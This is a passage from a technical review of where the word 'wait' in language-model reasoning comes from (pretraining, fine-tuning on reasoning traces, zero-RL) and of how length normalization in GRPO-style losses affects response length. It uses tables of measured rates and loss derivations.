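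A direct test would repeat mid-training without the traces and count how often the model writes "wait". Ettinger and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training two models on 100 billion tokens each, one with instruction data and reasoning traces in the mixture and one without. The model trained with both scored better on every group of benchmarks. Comparing how often the two models write "wait" would narrow down its source considerably, although the effect of the traces would still have to be separated from that of the instruction data.

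The word "wait" also doesn't always introduce a check. The panel of human annotators who audited the revisions judged 2 of 27 uses from the end of pretraining or earlier to be reflective, and 15 of 27 (56%) from mid-training. Kou and colleagues had decided in advance to describe the mid-training uses as reflective only if at least 75% passed, so they report the mid-training figure only as a count of the word.

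Even though the share of reflective uses was low, their rate rose from about 0.003 per 1,000 tokens before mid-training to roughly 2.2 after, if the sample is representative. The word's position in a sentence is a poor guide to whether a use is reflective. After mid-training, 88.6% of uses opened their sentence, as one would expect of someone interrupting themselves, but the annotators judged barely half to be reflective.

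### Which other base models write it?

Olmo 3 is not unusual among recent base models. Kou and colleagues measured many others on MATH-500 and found rates from zero to almost 5 per 1,000 tokens.

| Base model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.31 |
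| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.96 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.18 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.94 |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 |

Xiaomi's MiMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which both had reasoning data in their pretraining mixtures, write "wait" at rates close to Olmo 3's. The Qwen 2.5 and 3 generations almost never write it on these problems, but all four of the Qwen 3.5 models tested do, so a claim about what "base models" do may hold for only some generations.

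Knowing that a model was trained on "reasoning data" is not enough to predict whether it will write "wait". Qwen3's developers also describe a pretraining stage with extra science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, but the Qwen3 base models hardly use the word. It is unclear whether that stage included reasoning traces. Reasoning data can include both textbook solutions and traces full of second thoughts, but only the traces are likely to teach a model to interrupt itself.

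### Fine-tuning on traces supplies the word

Models can also start writing "wait" after pretraining. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models that started without the word and were then fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Afterwards, 13 of them used it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B went from essentially none to 3.25 per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and Microsoft's Phi-4 went from none to 1.56 in its reasoning version.

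The exception is OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, the model that opens so many of its sentences with "but". It also opens sentences with "perhaps" 28.1 times per 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on traces seems to have given it words for hesitation too, but different ones. This suggests that a model picks up the particular phrasing of the traces it is trained on, and that "wait" is the most common choice.

Comparing released models can't rule out other causes, because their training differs in many ways. To isolate the effect of the word, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", on 512 correct traces whose sentences open with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.60 times when fine-tuned on only 64 such traces. When they deleted the word from the same traces and fine-tuned again, the rate was about 0.03 with either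 number of traces, so the word in the training text caused the increase.

Just 64 examples were enough, but a model trains on little else during fine-tuning. The same 64 traces scattered among trillions of tokens of web text might have no noticeable effect.

Fine-tuning can also lower the word's rate, sometimes to zero. Olmo 2's rate fell from 0.16 to zero after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. MiMo's fell from 4.95 to 3.77 when its developers fine-tuned it on traces. Olmo 3's barely changed with fine-tuning, from 5.1 to 4.8. Imitation should produce these changes, since a model that learns to copy its examples should end up using a word about as often as it appears in them.

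### Checking and "wait" have separate histories

Two findings about the Qwen2.5 base models seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found in their survey that these models already reflect, using phrases such as "check again", "recheck" and "verify again". But Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B wrote "wait" 0 times in 424,454 tokens. At the Olmo 3 base model's rate, it would have written the word about 2,100 times.

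Model size doesn't explain the difference. Kou and colleagues also tested the three smaller Qwen2.5 models from the survey, and each wrote "wait" fewer than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. The two results are compatible because Qwen2.5 models had learned to check their work but used phrases other than "wait" to do so.

A model can therefore learn to check its work from one part of the training data and learn the word "wait" from another. Essential AI found that the ability to recover from mistakes grew steadily during pretraining, and was surprised to see so much explicit self-reflection in models trained on ordinary web text. In Olmo 3, "wait" stayed rare throughout pretraining, then rose abruptly when training moved to a data mixture that contained reasoning traces. A developer could add the word to a model that already checks its work, or teach a model to check its work without saying "wait".

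A model may respond to the word without writing it itself. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step and had Qwen2.5-32B continue. According to an AI judge, the model revised the step 36.2 percentage points more often after "Wait," but this result is unreliable because the judge agreed poorly with human annotators on such cases. A second measure, which looked for changed values in the text, found no difference. It was even less reliable, since a check of 50 supposed changes confirmed only five. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the effect is, and may not show that it exists.

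The distinction also matters for the "aha moment" in R1-Zero. If a model switched from "let me recheck" to "wait" during training, its use of "wait" would rise steeply even if it didn't check its work more often.

A prior habit affects how easily training can change the word's frequency, through the factor p(1 − p) in the earlier formula, though it doesn't by itself explain a later rise. For the same difference in reward, the average push is about 475 times as strong where the model writes "wait" with probability 0.05 as where the probability is 0.0001. Training can therefore increase a word the model already uses much more easily than one it hardly uses, so it matters whether zero-RL can produce "wait" from a base model that lacks it.

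The Olmo 3 base model writes "wait" about 5 times per 1,000 tokens. Imitation of reasoning traces can explain that rate, since QwQ writes the word about as often. Imitation can't easily explain the rise to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens during zero-RL, when the model was no longer being trained to copy text. Something in the reinforcement learning must have raised the rate, though it doesn't do so under every training recipe, even with the same base model.

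## Can reinforcement learning create a marker that the base model does not use?

Reinforcement learning has few chances to strengthen a word that the model almost never writes. The model could still write it, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small. The practical question is whether training can turn a negligible probability into regular use.

### How a rare word would have to spread

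Suppose a base model writes "wait" once in every 400,000 tokens. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-RL training that sampled 64 responses to each of 128 questions at every step, or 8,192 responses. If these average 500 tokens, each step produces about 4.1 million tokens and about ten uses of "wait". At the same length, R1-Zero's 512 responses per step would contain less than one use on average.

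Few of these uses teach the model much. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward, and *SRPO* reports that this was true of nearly half its groups. In the other groups, whether a response is correct depends mostly on its other 499 tokens. With about five informative examples per step, chance can easily outweigh a small benefit from the word. A consistent benefit could still build up over 1,000 steps, which would produce about 10,000 uses.

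The earlier formula for the average push gives a rough idea of how long this would take. The push acts on the log-odds of the word and is proportional to p(1 − p). Converting a change in log-odds into a change in p brings in the same factor again, so the probability of a rare word grows in proportion to p². If the benefit stays constant, the result is

1/p = 1/p₀ − ct

where p₀ is the starting probability, t is training time, and c is larger when the word helps more or the learning rate is higher.

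If one token in twenty is a natural place for "wait", a rate of 1 in 400,000 means a probability of 1 in 20,000 at those places. Raising it to 1 in 100 takes 19,900 units of time, compared with 100 units for a word that starts at 1 in 200. Most of the growth comes late. Halfway through, the rare word's probability has only doubled, to about 1 in 10,000. With a tenth of the time left it is 1 in 2,090, and it then grows about twentyfold. A small, constant benefit could therefore produce a late jump like the one in R1-Zero's use of "wait", without a sudden discovery. Real training is less regular, since optimizers rescale their updates and what a model learns in one context affects others.

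The algorithm can also hold back a rare word. PPO and GRPO usually apply clipping, which stops a token's probability from increasing further once it has risen by 20% within a batch of responses. *DAPO* (2025), a report on another large zero-RL run, points out that this restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% for this reason. But a word that rose by 20% in every batch would still go from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 in about 29 batches, so the shortage of examples is probably the larger problem. Clipping could not have limited any word in Hu and colleagues' runs, because they updated their model only once per batch.

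### Eighteen runs from base models without "wait"

Kou and colleagues compared zero-RL models with their base models, counting only runs whose base model wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Eighteen runs from nine base models qualified. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs the trained model still wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. The table shows eight of the runs.

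| Trained by | Base model | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0.002 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.2% → 81.8% | 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.4% → 83.8% | 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0.005 |
| Kou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% → 76.0% | 0 |
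| Kou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 41.2% → 84.1% | 0.03 |
| General-Reasoner project | Qwen3-14B | 79.2% → 85.2% | 0.04 |
| General-Reasoner project | Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | 0.29 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, in the top row, almost never writes "wait", even after reinforcement learning on nearly ten million responses. Hu and colleagues trained it for 1,100 steps on about 129,000 problems and another 100 steps on the roughly 13,000 that were hardest for it, with 8,192 responses per step. The reward depended only on the answer, and there was no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Kou and colleagues sampled 2,379,766 tokens from the trained model and found "wait" only four times, or about once in 600,000 tokens. They found none in 424,454 tokens from the base model, but that isn't evidence of even a small rise, because a sample of that size could easily contain none at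 the same rate.

The gain of 80.6 points overstates how much the model learned about mathematics, because the base model scores poorly under this run's prompt template, which requires the reasoning and the answer to be inside particular tags. The same base model scored 35.8% or 50.4% under the prompts that Kou and colleagues used with other runs. Measured from 50.4%, the gain would be 41 points, which is still a large improvement without "wait".

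Hu and colleagues' own report, by contrast, suggests that reflection increased during training. They counted responses containing any of five patterns: "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively," and "however,". Around step 680, reward and response length began to rise faster, as did the average length of correct responses containing one of the patterns. The team also read responses from before and after that point and found more pronounced reflection in the later ones. "Wait" can't account for much of this, since both of the released models in the table almost never write it. "However" is a more likely explanation. By the end of Kou and colleagues' own three training runs, which started from Qwen2.5-Math models, "however" made up at least 99.6% of the reflective words and phrases that opened sentences, so "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" had not replaced "wait".

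### Which runs counted

Kou and colleagues set the criteria for a counterexample before evaluating the released models. The trained model had to write "wait" at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, and the 95% intervals had to show a clear increase over the base model.

They added another rule after some models scored far below their published accuracy. A released model counted only if it reached at least half its published MATH-500 accuracy in their tests and fewer than 20% of its responses were truncated. The rule is reasonable, because a model that isn't working properly may not write as it normally would. It excluded three of Zeng and colleagues' models, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Rules added after seeing some of the results deserve suspicion, but this one excluded no counterexamples. Without it, the word stayed rare in 22 of 23 runs.

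A more serious weakness is that the 18 runs are not independent tests. Fourteen start from Qwen2.5 models, including four from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Three start from Qwen3 models and one from a Mistral model. The count is strong evidence about Qwen2.5 but much weaker evidence about base models in general.

### The exception

The General-Reasoner run on Qwen3-4B-Base is the one clear counterexample. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often. Most uses opened a sentence and introduced a correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The rate varied between 0.14 and 0.37 when Kou and colleagues changed the random seed or the sampling settings, so the increase was not limited to one sample. Zero-RL can therefore turn an extremely rare marker into one that a model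 uses regularly, although the Olmo 3 base model writes "wait" about 17 times as often before any reinforcement learning.

Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in this base model, perhaps because Qwen3's pretraining data included reasoning traces. Their other results give this some support. When they tested the same base model under different settings for their own GRPO run, it wrote "wait" about 0.02 times per 1,000 tokens, so a word can look much rarer in one sample of responses than in another. During that run, the rate rose to 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, then fell to 0.03 by step 400. The General-Reasoner run on Qwen3-14B went from no uses to 0.04, just under the threshold. All three Qwen3 runs showed some growth at some point, while none of the Qwen2.5 runs did. This suggests that the base model matters, but the different outcomes on Qwen3-4B suggest that the training recipe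 matters too.

Calling a word "latent" could explain away any counterexample. Measuring the probability that the base model gives "Wait" at the start of each sentence in a set of worked solutions would be more convincing. This could detect a probability of one in a million even if the word never appeared in a sample. If the word was latent in Qwen3-4B, its probability should be well above that in Qwen2.5 models of a similar size.

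### Reports that reflection emerged

Other projects have reported reflective language emerging during reinforcement learning. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero-RL to a model with a trillion parameters. Like *DAPO* and *SRPO*, these reports don't establish that "wait" was new to their models.

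| Report | Starting model | Evidence of reflective language | Starting rate of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | An example containing "wait a moment" | Not reported; Kou and colleagues later found it below 0.01 per 1,000 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Frequencies of words such as "check", "verify" and "yet" | Not reported |
| *SRPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Responses containing any of a list of words, including "wait", "but" and "maybe" | Not reported |
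| Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5-1T-Base | Example responses, some containing "Wait" | Not reported |

The *DAPO* example appears to be an isolated case. Kou and colleagues found that the trained model, like its base, writes "wait" less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. *DAPO* also sampled 8,192 responses per step, so even a very rare phrase would appear in at least one of them. The run is missing from the 18 only because its developers published no MATH-500 accuracy to compare against.

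*SRPO* trained its model on mathematics and then added programming problems. The team found little evidence of reflection early on and a clear increase later. But it counted a response as reflective if it contained even one listed word, such as "but". Longer responses are more likely to contain such a word, and the model's responses became longer during the mathematics stage. *SRPO* also started from the same base model as *DAPO* and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, neither of which started using "wait". Listed words other than "wait" probably account for most of the increase, although confirming this would require a separate count of each word.

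Xie and colleagues found no sudden "aha moment". The words they tracked gradually became more frequent over the first 1,800 steps, and the model already showed some reflection by step 10. Their main run started from a model that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it can't show what reinforcement learning would create from a base model. They found that a base model and an instruction-tuned one had very similar curves for accuracy, reward and response length, but that comparison did not include the tracked words.

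In Xie and colleagues' results, the trained model often wrote "re-evaluate" but almost never "reevaluate". The two spellings mean the same thing, so usefulness is unlikely to explain the difference. They suggest that the model prefers the spelling it saw more often in pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning may have favoured reconsidering a step, while pretraining determined which spelling the model used.

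The *Ring-Zero* run should have had the best chance of creating a new marker. Tang and colleagues argue that base models rarely write out their reasoning because the necessary tokens have very low probabilities, and they chose an algorithm that amplifies such tokens. It limits a token's weight in an update, whereas standard clipping can remove the token entirely. In tests on a related model with 104 billion parameters, it learned faster than *DAPO*, which learned faster than GRPO, though the faster methods were also less stable.

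The resulting model does write "Wait", for example when it goes back over an integral in a problem about a cylindrical tank. But Tang and colleagues did not count the word before or after training, so they can't say whether it became more common. They attribute the model's informal style, including phrases such as "brain fart", to internet forums and records of people thinking in the pretraining data. They also say that reinforcement learning cannot invent concepts or proof techniques that are absent from that data.

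Their results suggest that the sampling obstacle can sometimes be overcome. Early in training, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose before levelling off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. Training had therefore made it easier to find some solutions that the earlier model would usually have missed in 1,024 attempts. A model can apply what it learns on one problem to another, so it need not find every rare solution separately by chance. The same might be true of a rare word, but these results concern correct answers, not wording.

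### Larger models, other tasks and new behaviour

Kou and colleagues note that their zero-RL evidence covers models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with outcome rewards on mathematics in English. R1-Zero's base model is far larger, with 671 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues began their study because it was unclear whether smaller models would develop in the same way. R1-Zero's base model also used "wait" before reinforcement learning, since researchers have found the word in its responses.

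Model size may matter. Tang and colleagues needed a specially designed reward to get their 104-billion-parameter model to verify its work, but their trillion-parameter model did so without one. The training task matters too. In the *SRPO* experiments, a model trained only on mathematics re-examined its steps on mathematics problems and also tried to reason step by step on programming problems. A model trained only on code gave short, direct answers with little explicit reasoning.

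This evidence doesn't rule out reinforcement learning creating a new habit of checking, because a model can check its work without writing "wait". The *SRPO* model sometimes solved a mathematics problem and then wrote a program to verify the result. The change was more striking in Mistral-Small-24B, where GPT-4o's labels showed a steep rise in verification and backtracking while "wait" remained almost absent. If those labels are at least roughly right, the model learned during reinforcement learning to check its work using other words.

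## Does length normalization in the training loss produce more markers?

A training loss that makes a model write longer wrong answers could raise its marker count even if none of its checks were useful. Liu and colleagues found such a bias in the GRPO objective, which divides each response's loss by its length, and they designed Dr. GRPO to remove it. Other researchers dispute how much the bias lengthens answers, and some dispute whether it lengthens or shortens them. Their experiments measure length and accuracy but not how often the model writes "wait", so the evidence on markers consists of some arithmetic and a few indirect comparisons.

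### How dividing by length creates a bias

GRPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

J_GRPO = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

G is the number of responses in the group, Lᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and Aᵢ is the response's advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current model's probability for token t divided by the probability under the model that wrote the response, so it starts at 1. The clip function applies the clipping limit, and the formula leaves out the KL penalty.

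Dr. GRPO replaces the response's own length with a constant C, and the advantage with the plain difference from the group's mean:

J_Dr = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/C) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜDᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Dᵢ), where Dᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

The constant can be the maximum response length. Its value affects only the overall size of the updates, because it is the same for every response.

At the start of an update, when every ratio is 1, GRPO weights each token in response i by Aᵢ/Lᵢ, the response's advantage divided by its length. If a correct response has an advantage of +1, each token gets +0.002 when the response is 500 tokens long and +0.001 when it is 1,000. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.001 at 1,000 tokens but only −0.00025 at 4,000. GRPO therefore reinforces each token more when a correct response is shorter and penalizes each token less when a wrong response is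 longer.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object to this argument because a longer response also has more tokens to add up, so the sum grows along with the divisor. They are right that the pushes on a response's tokens add up to Aᵢ whatever its length. But the bias follows from a standard identity in reinforcement learning that doesn't depend on comparing single tokens. If training pushes every token of a response with the same weight w, the average update increases the expected value of w. With a constant divisor, w is the reward minus a mean, so training increases the average reward. With length normalization, w is that difference divided by the response's length, so the training goal is different.

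Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. Partway through one attempt, it goes wrong and has only a 10% chance of a correct answer, whether it stops at 1,000 tokens or continues to 4,000. Leaving out the standard deviation, stopping has an expected weight of (0.1 − 0.5)/1,000 = −0.0004, and continuing has (0.1 − 0.5)/4,000 = −0.0001. Training therefore favours continuing, even though the extra tokens don't make a correct answer more likely. If the attempt had a 90% chance of being correct instead, the weights would be +0.0004 and +0.0001, and training would favour stopping. With a constant divisor, stopping and continuing would have equal weights in both cases.

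The bias arises only if the model has some indication of how the attempt is going. If its chance of success at that point equals the average for the question, both weights are zero and length normalization favours neither choice.

### The same division in PPO code

PPO as published sums the per-token terms of a response without dividing by its length. Liu and colleagues checked the PPO code of five open-source projects (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divided by response length. This discrepancy predates GRPO. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every training sequence fills a context of the same length, so averaging over tokens only divides by a constant and helps with numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, responses differ in length, so dividing by length introduces a bias.

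So the name of an algorithm doesn't show whether a run used length normalization. Some projects call their method PPO but divide each response's loss by its length in their code. Others call it GRPO but average over all the tokens in a group, weighting them equally, as *DAPO* does.

### What it does to "wait"

Training pushes a word each time the word appears in a response. If response i contains mᵢ uses of "wait", the pushes on those uses add up to

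Aᵢ × mᵢ/Lᵢ with length normalization, and Aᵢ × mᵢ/C with a fixed divisor

The first is the advantage times the marker rate (here per token), and the second is proportional to the advantage times the marker count. The table calculates both for a group of two correct and two wrong answers, with a fixed divisor of 4,000. Both columns use advantages of +1 and −1 so that only the divisor differs.

| Answer | Tokens | Uses of "wait" | Push with length normalization | Push with fixed divisor |
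|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 2 | +0.004 | +0.0005 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 5 | +0.005 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 5 | −0.005 | −0.00125 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | 20 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Total | | | −0.001 | −0.0045 |

Both totals are negative, so both losses discourage "wait". Length normalization weakens this effect, because the 20 uses in the longest wrong answer count for no more than the 5 in the shorter one, but it does not reverse it. The normalized loss would favour "wait" only if correct answers had a higher marker rate than wrong ones, and a preference for length would not be the reason.

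Normalization also weakens updates that encourage the word. If the first two answers were wrong and the last two correct, the total would be +0.001 with normalization and +0.0045 with a fixed divisor, so the fixed divisor would encourage the word more.

This first-order illustration treats the pushes on "wait" as if they affected only that word, although all of a model's choices share parameters. It also ignores competition between words. Training on the long wrong answer pushes down the probability of all 4,000 of its tokens, so "wait" becomes rarer only if it is pushed down more than the words that could have taken its place.

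A simple correction is to count only how far each answer's uses are above or below the expected number. At 5 uses per 1,000 tokens, the four answers should contain 2.5, 5, 5 and 20 uses. Only the first differs, with half a use too few. The totals become −0.001 with length normalization and −0.000125 with the fixed divisor, so the push against the word is now stronger with normalization. Whether normalization protects the word therefore depends on the counting method, but it doesn't favour the word in this group under either method.

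Group totals can miss what happens at the end of an answer, where "wait" is often the alternative to stopping. In the earlier example, the model had gone astray and could stop at 1,000 tokens or carry on to 4,000. Length normalization favors carrying on with "Wait, let me check that again", because it penalizes the longer failure less. In an attempt that is going well, it discourages the same word, because the extra length reduces the credit for a correct answer. A length bias could therefore increase purposeless uses of "wait" in wrong answers while reducing them in correct ones. The net effect would depend on which kind of answer is more common and how well the model can tell them apart.

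### Experiments that change the loss

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on questions from MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Response length rose along with reward under both losses. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

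Liu and colleagues also compared the losses on a Llama-3.2-3B model. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, the pattern DeepSeek's report made famous. Under Dr. GRPO, length grew much less. They warn that someone who saw only the GRPO curves might conclude that long reasoning had emerged in Llama.

In these results, the extra length appears in wrong answers, as the derivation predicted. But responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, so the bias explains only part of the growth.

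Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalization. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is about 0.24 when one is correct and 0.5 when half are. Dividing by it roughly doubles the relative weight of the harder question. Hard questions tend to need longer answers, so dropping the division could account for some of the difference in length.

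*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of the original GRPO averaging with *DAPO*'s averaging over all tokens in the group, because it divides by the standard deviation in both cases. With the original averaging, wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base became much longer than correct ones, and training was unstable. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the loss did not suppress long wrong answers enough.

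The same averaging caused no such instability in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, likely because its responses to a single question varied less in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the fine-tuned one. When responses have similar lengths, dividing by length is almost the same as dividing by a constant. The bias should therefore matter more in zero-RL, which starts from a base model, than in models that have already learned to write long traces.

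In the same work, Nohara and colleagues failed to replicate the results of Group Filtered Policy Optimization, a method meant to shorten responses by training only on the shortest ones in each group. They sampled 16 responses per question and kept the 8 shortest, but responses became longer than in a run without the filter, in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. They suggest that the filter removed long wrong answers from training, so the model no longer learned to avoid them. Length normalization is a milder version of the same problem because it weakens the penalty on each token of those answers, whereas the filter removes the penalty entirely.

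### Learning from wrong answers

Two other studies separated the effects of training on correct and wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with filtered fine-tuning, a simpler method in which the model writes responses, a program marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A second version of this method also makes the wrong ones less likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

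Correct answers became slightly longer under GRPO and under the version trained on both correct and wrong answers, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When the model trained only on its correct answers, correct answers stayed about the same length, and wrong answers remained similar in length to them. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to giving every token in a response the same advantage and scaling that advantage by length in the loss.

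Their experiment shows that training on wrong answers matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because leaving out the wrong answers removes the whole penalty, not just the part that depends on length. The difference could also come partly from which questions the models still got wrong. GRPO reached 71.4% accuracy on Countdown, compared with 53.6% for training on correct answers only. The remaining failures under GRPO were probably on harder puzzles, where long attempts are expected. Comparing the models on the same unsolved puzzles would avoid this problem.

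Mu, Zeng and colleagues (*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones, then repeated both runs with the unbiased loss that Liu and colleagues proposed. They report accuracy instead of length, but they also tested each model with its output limited to 8,192 tokens. The drop in accuracy under this limit roughly indicates how much a model relies on long responses.

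| Training | Drop on AIME 2024 | Drop on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only, original loss | 5.26 points | 4.76 points |
| Wrong answers only, unbiased loss | 4.90 points | 4.24 points |
| Correct answers only, original loss | 3.75 points | 2.41 points |
| Correct answers only, unbiased loss | 3.70 points | 2.56 points |

Before this training, the limit lowered the model's score by 9.58 points on AIME and 10.39 on AMC, so both kinds of training made it less dependent on long outputs. This is probably because they used the same 8,192-token limit. Training on wrong answers reduced the dependence less than training on correct ones. The unbiased loss narrowed this gap between the two kinds of training by about a fifth on AIME and somewhat more than a quarter on AMC. If this rough measure is right, the division by length did not cause most of the gap. But this model was fine-tuned on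 R1's traces, and the comparison by Nohara and colleagues suggests that the bias is weaker in such models.

Fatemi and colleagues offer a reason why wrong answers might lengthen responses whatever divisor the loss uses. Every finished response ends with a stop token. Training on a wrong answer makes that token less likely at that point, so the model is more likely to continue next time, while training on a correct answer makes stopping there more likely. Dr. GRPO changes the size of these effects but does not remove them. The argument is incomplete, however, because training on a wrong answer also makes its other tokens less likely, including those that led the model to write so much.

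### Does the bias lengthen answers overall?

The derivation predicts shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, which doesn't say what will happen to the average. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, calculate the overall pressure on length by comparing the tokens that continue a response with the one that ends it. A response of L tokens has L − 1 of the former and one of the latter. If every token in response i has weight Aᵢ, the difference adds up to

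Σᵢ Aᵢ(Lᵢ − 2) = Σᵢ AᵢLᵢ = Gσ(L_correct − L_wrong)

The −2 drops out because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the two lengths are averages over the group's correct and wrong answers. Training favors longer responses only if correct answers are longer on average. Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever relation between length and correctness the model already has, and that a model cannot gain by lengthening its answers unless longer answers are correct more often.

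This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, because the two analyses use different losses. The version of GRPO in *CLIFF* averages over all tokens in the group, as *DAPO* does, so it does not divide by each response's own length. *CLIFF*'s conclusion applies to that loss and to one with a fixed divisor, but it is not evidence against a bias in the original GRPO.

For the original loss, each weight in the same calculation becomes Aᵢ/Lᵢ, and the total is −2 Σᵢ Aᵢ/Lᵢ. For the four answers in the earlier table, averaging over the group's 6,500 tokens gives −3,500/6,500, or about −0.54, while dividing by each response's length gives −0.0035. Both values favour shorter responses because the wrong answers are longer, but length normalization removes nearly all of the pressure. By this measure, the bias removes a restraint on length but does not by itself make responses longer. The measure is crude,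 though, because it counts every token before the last as a push towards length, even where stopping was never a realistic choice.

Published averages also make it hard to tell whether correct or wrong answers to the same question are longer, which is the comparison that matters for GRPO. Fatemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for wrong ones. Even Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 529 and 1,107. But these averages combine easy and hard questions, and hard questions lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes. Among answers to the same question, the correct ones might be longer. The averages do show that long wrong answers alone are not a sign of a biased loss.

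In the *CLIFF* experiments, Phi-4-mini's responses became longer during training on mathematics even under plain GRPO with the loss averaged over tokens. Responses can therefore grow longer even when the loss is not divided by each response's length.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, accept that GRPO has the bias but consider it minor. They argue that correct and wrong answers usually contribute about equally to an update, so the pressures to shorten correct answers and lengthen wrong ones largely cancel out. They found a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a related algorithm that computes one probability ratio for the whole response and clips the response as a unit. With commonly used settings, GSPO clips more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, so length normalization makes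 responses shorter.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text. With everything but the loss held constant, responses grew under GRPO and steadily shrank under GSPO. Multiplying each response's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length, made responses grow faster. Removing length normalization therefore lengthened responses here but shortened them in the Dr. GRPO experiments. Both results make sense if the direction of the effect depends on whether correct or wrong answers dominate the updates.

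The training questions also affect response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO with one set of visual and scientific questions, responses became much shorter. When they kept the same loss but added a set of harder mathematics problems, responses grew longer. They attribute this growth to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require.

Two other results show that neither GRPO nor its variants always lengthen responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), an audio model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to answer without writing out any reasoning, and its responses shrank to almost nothing. Nohara and colleagues varied the batch sizes when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its responses shrank when they updated the model many times on each batch of samples, and grew when they updated it only once.

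### Length growth in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning lengthens responses to problems the model can't solve, whether or not longer reasoning helps. Their main analysis is of PPO, which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from an unfinished response. PPO credits each token based on how much later results differ from the value model's predictions. A setting called λ reduces this credit as the distance between the token and the later result grows, so a token k places before the end receives about λᵏR, where R is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction.

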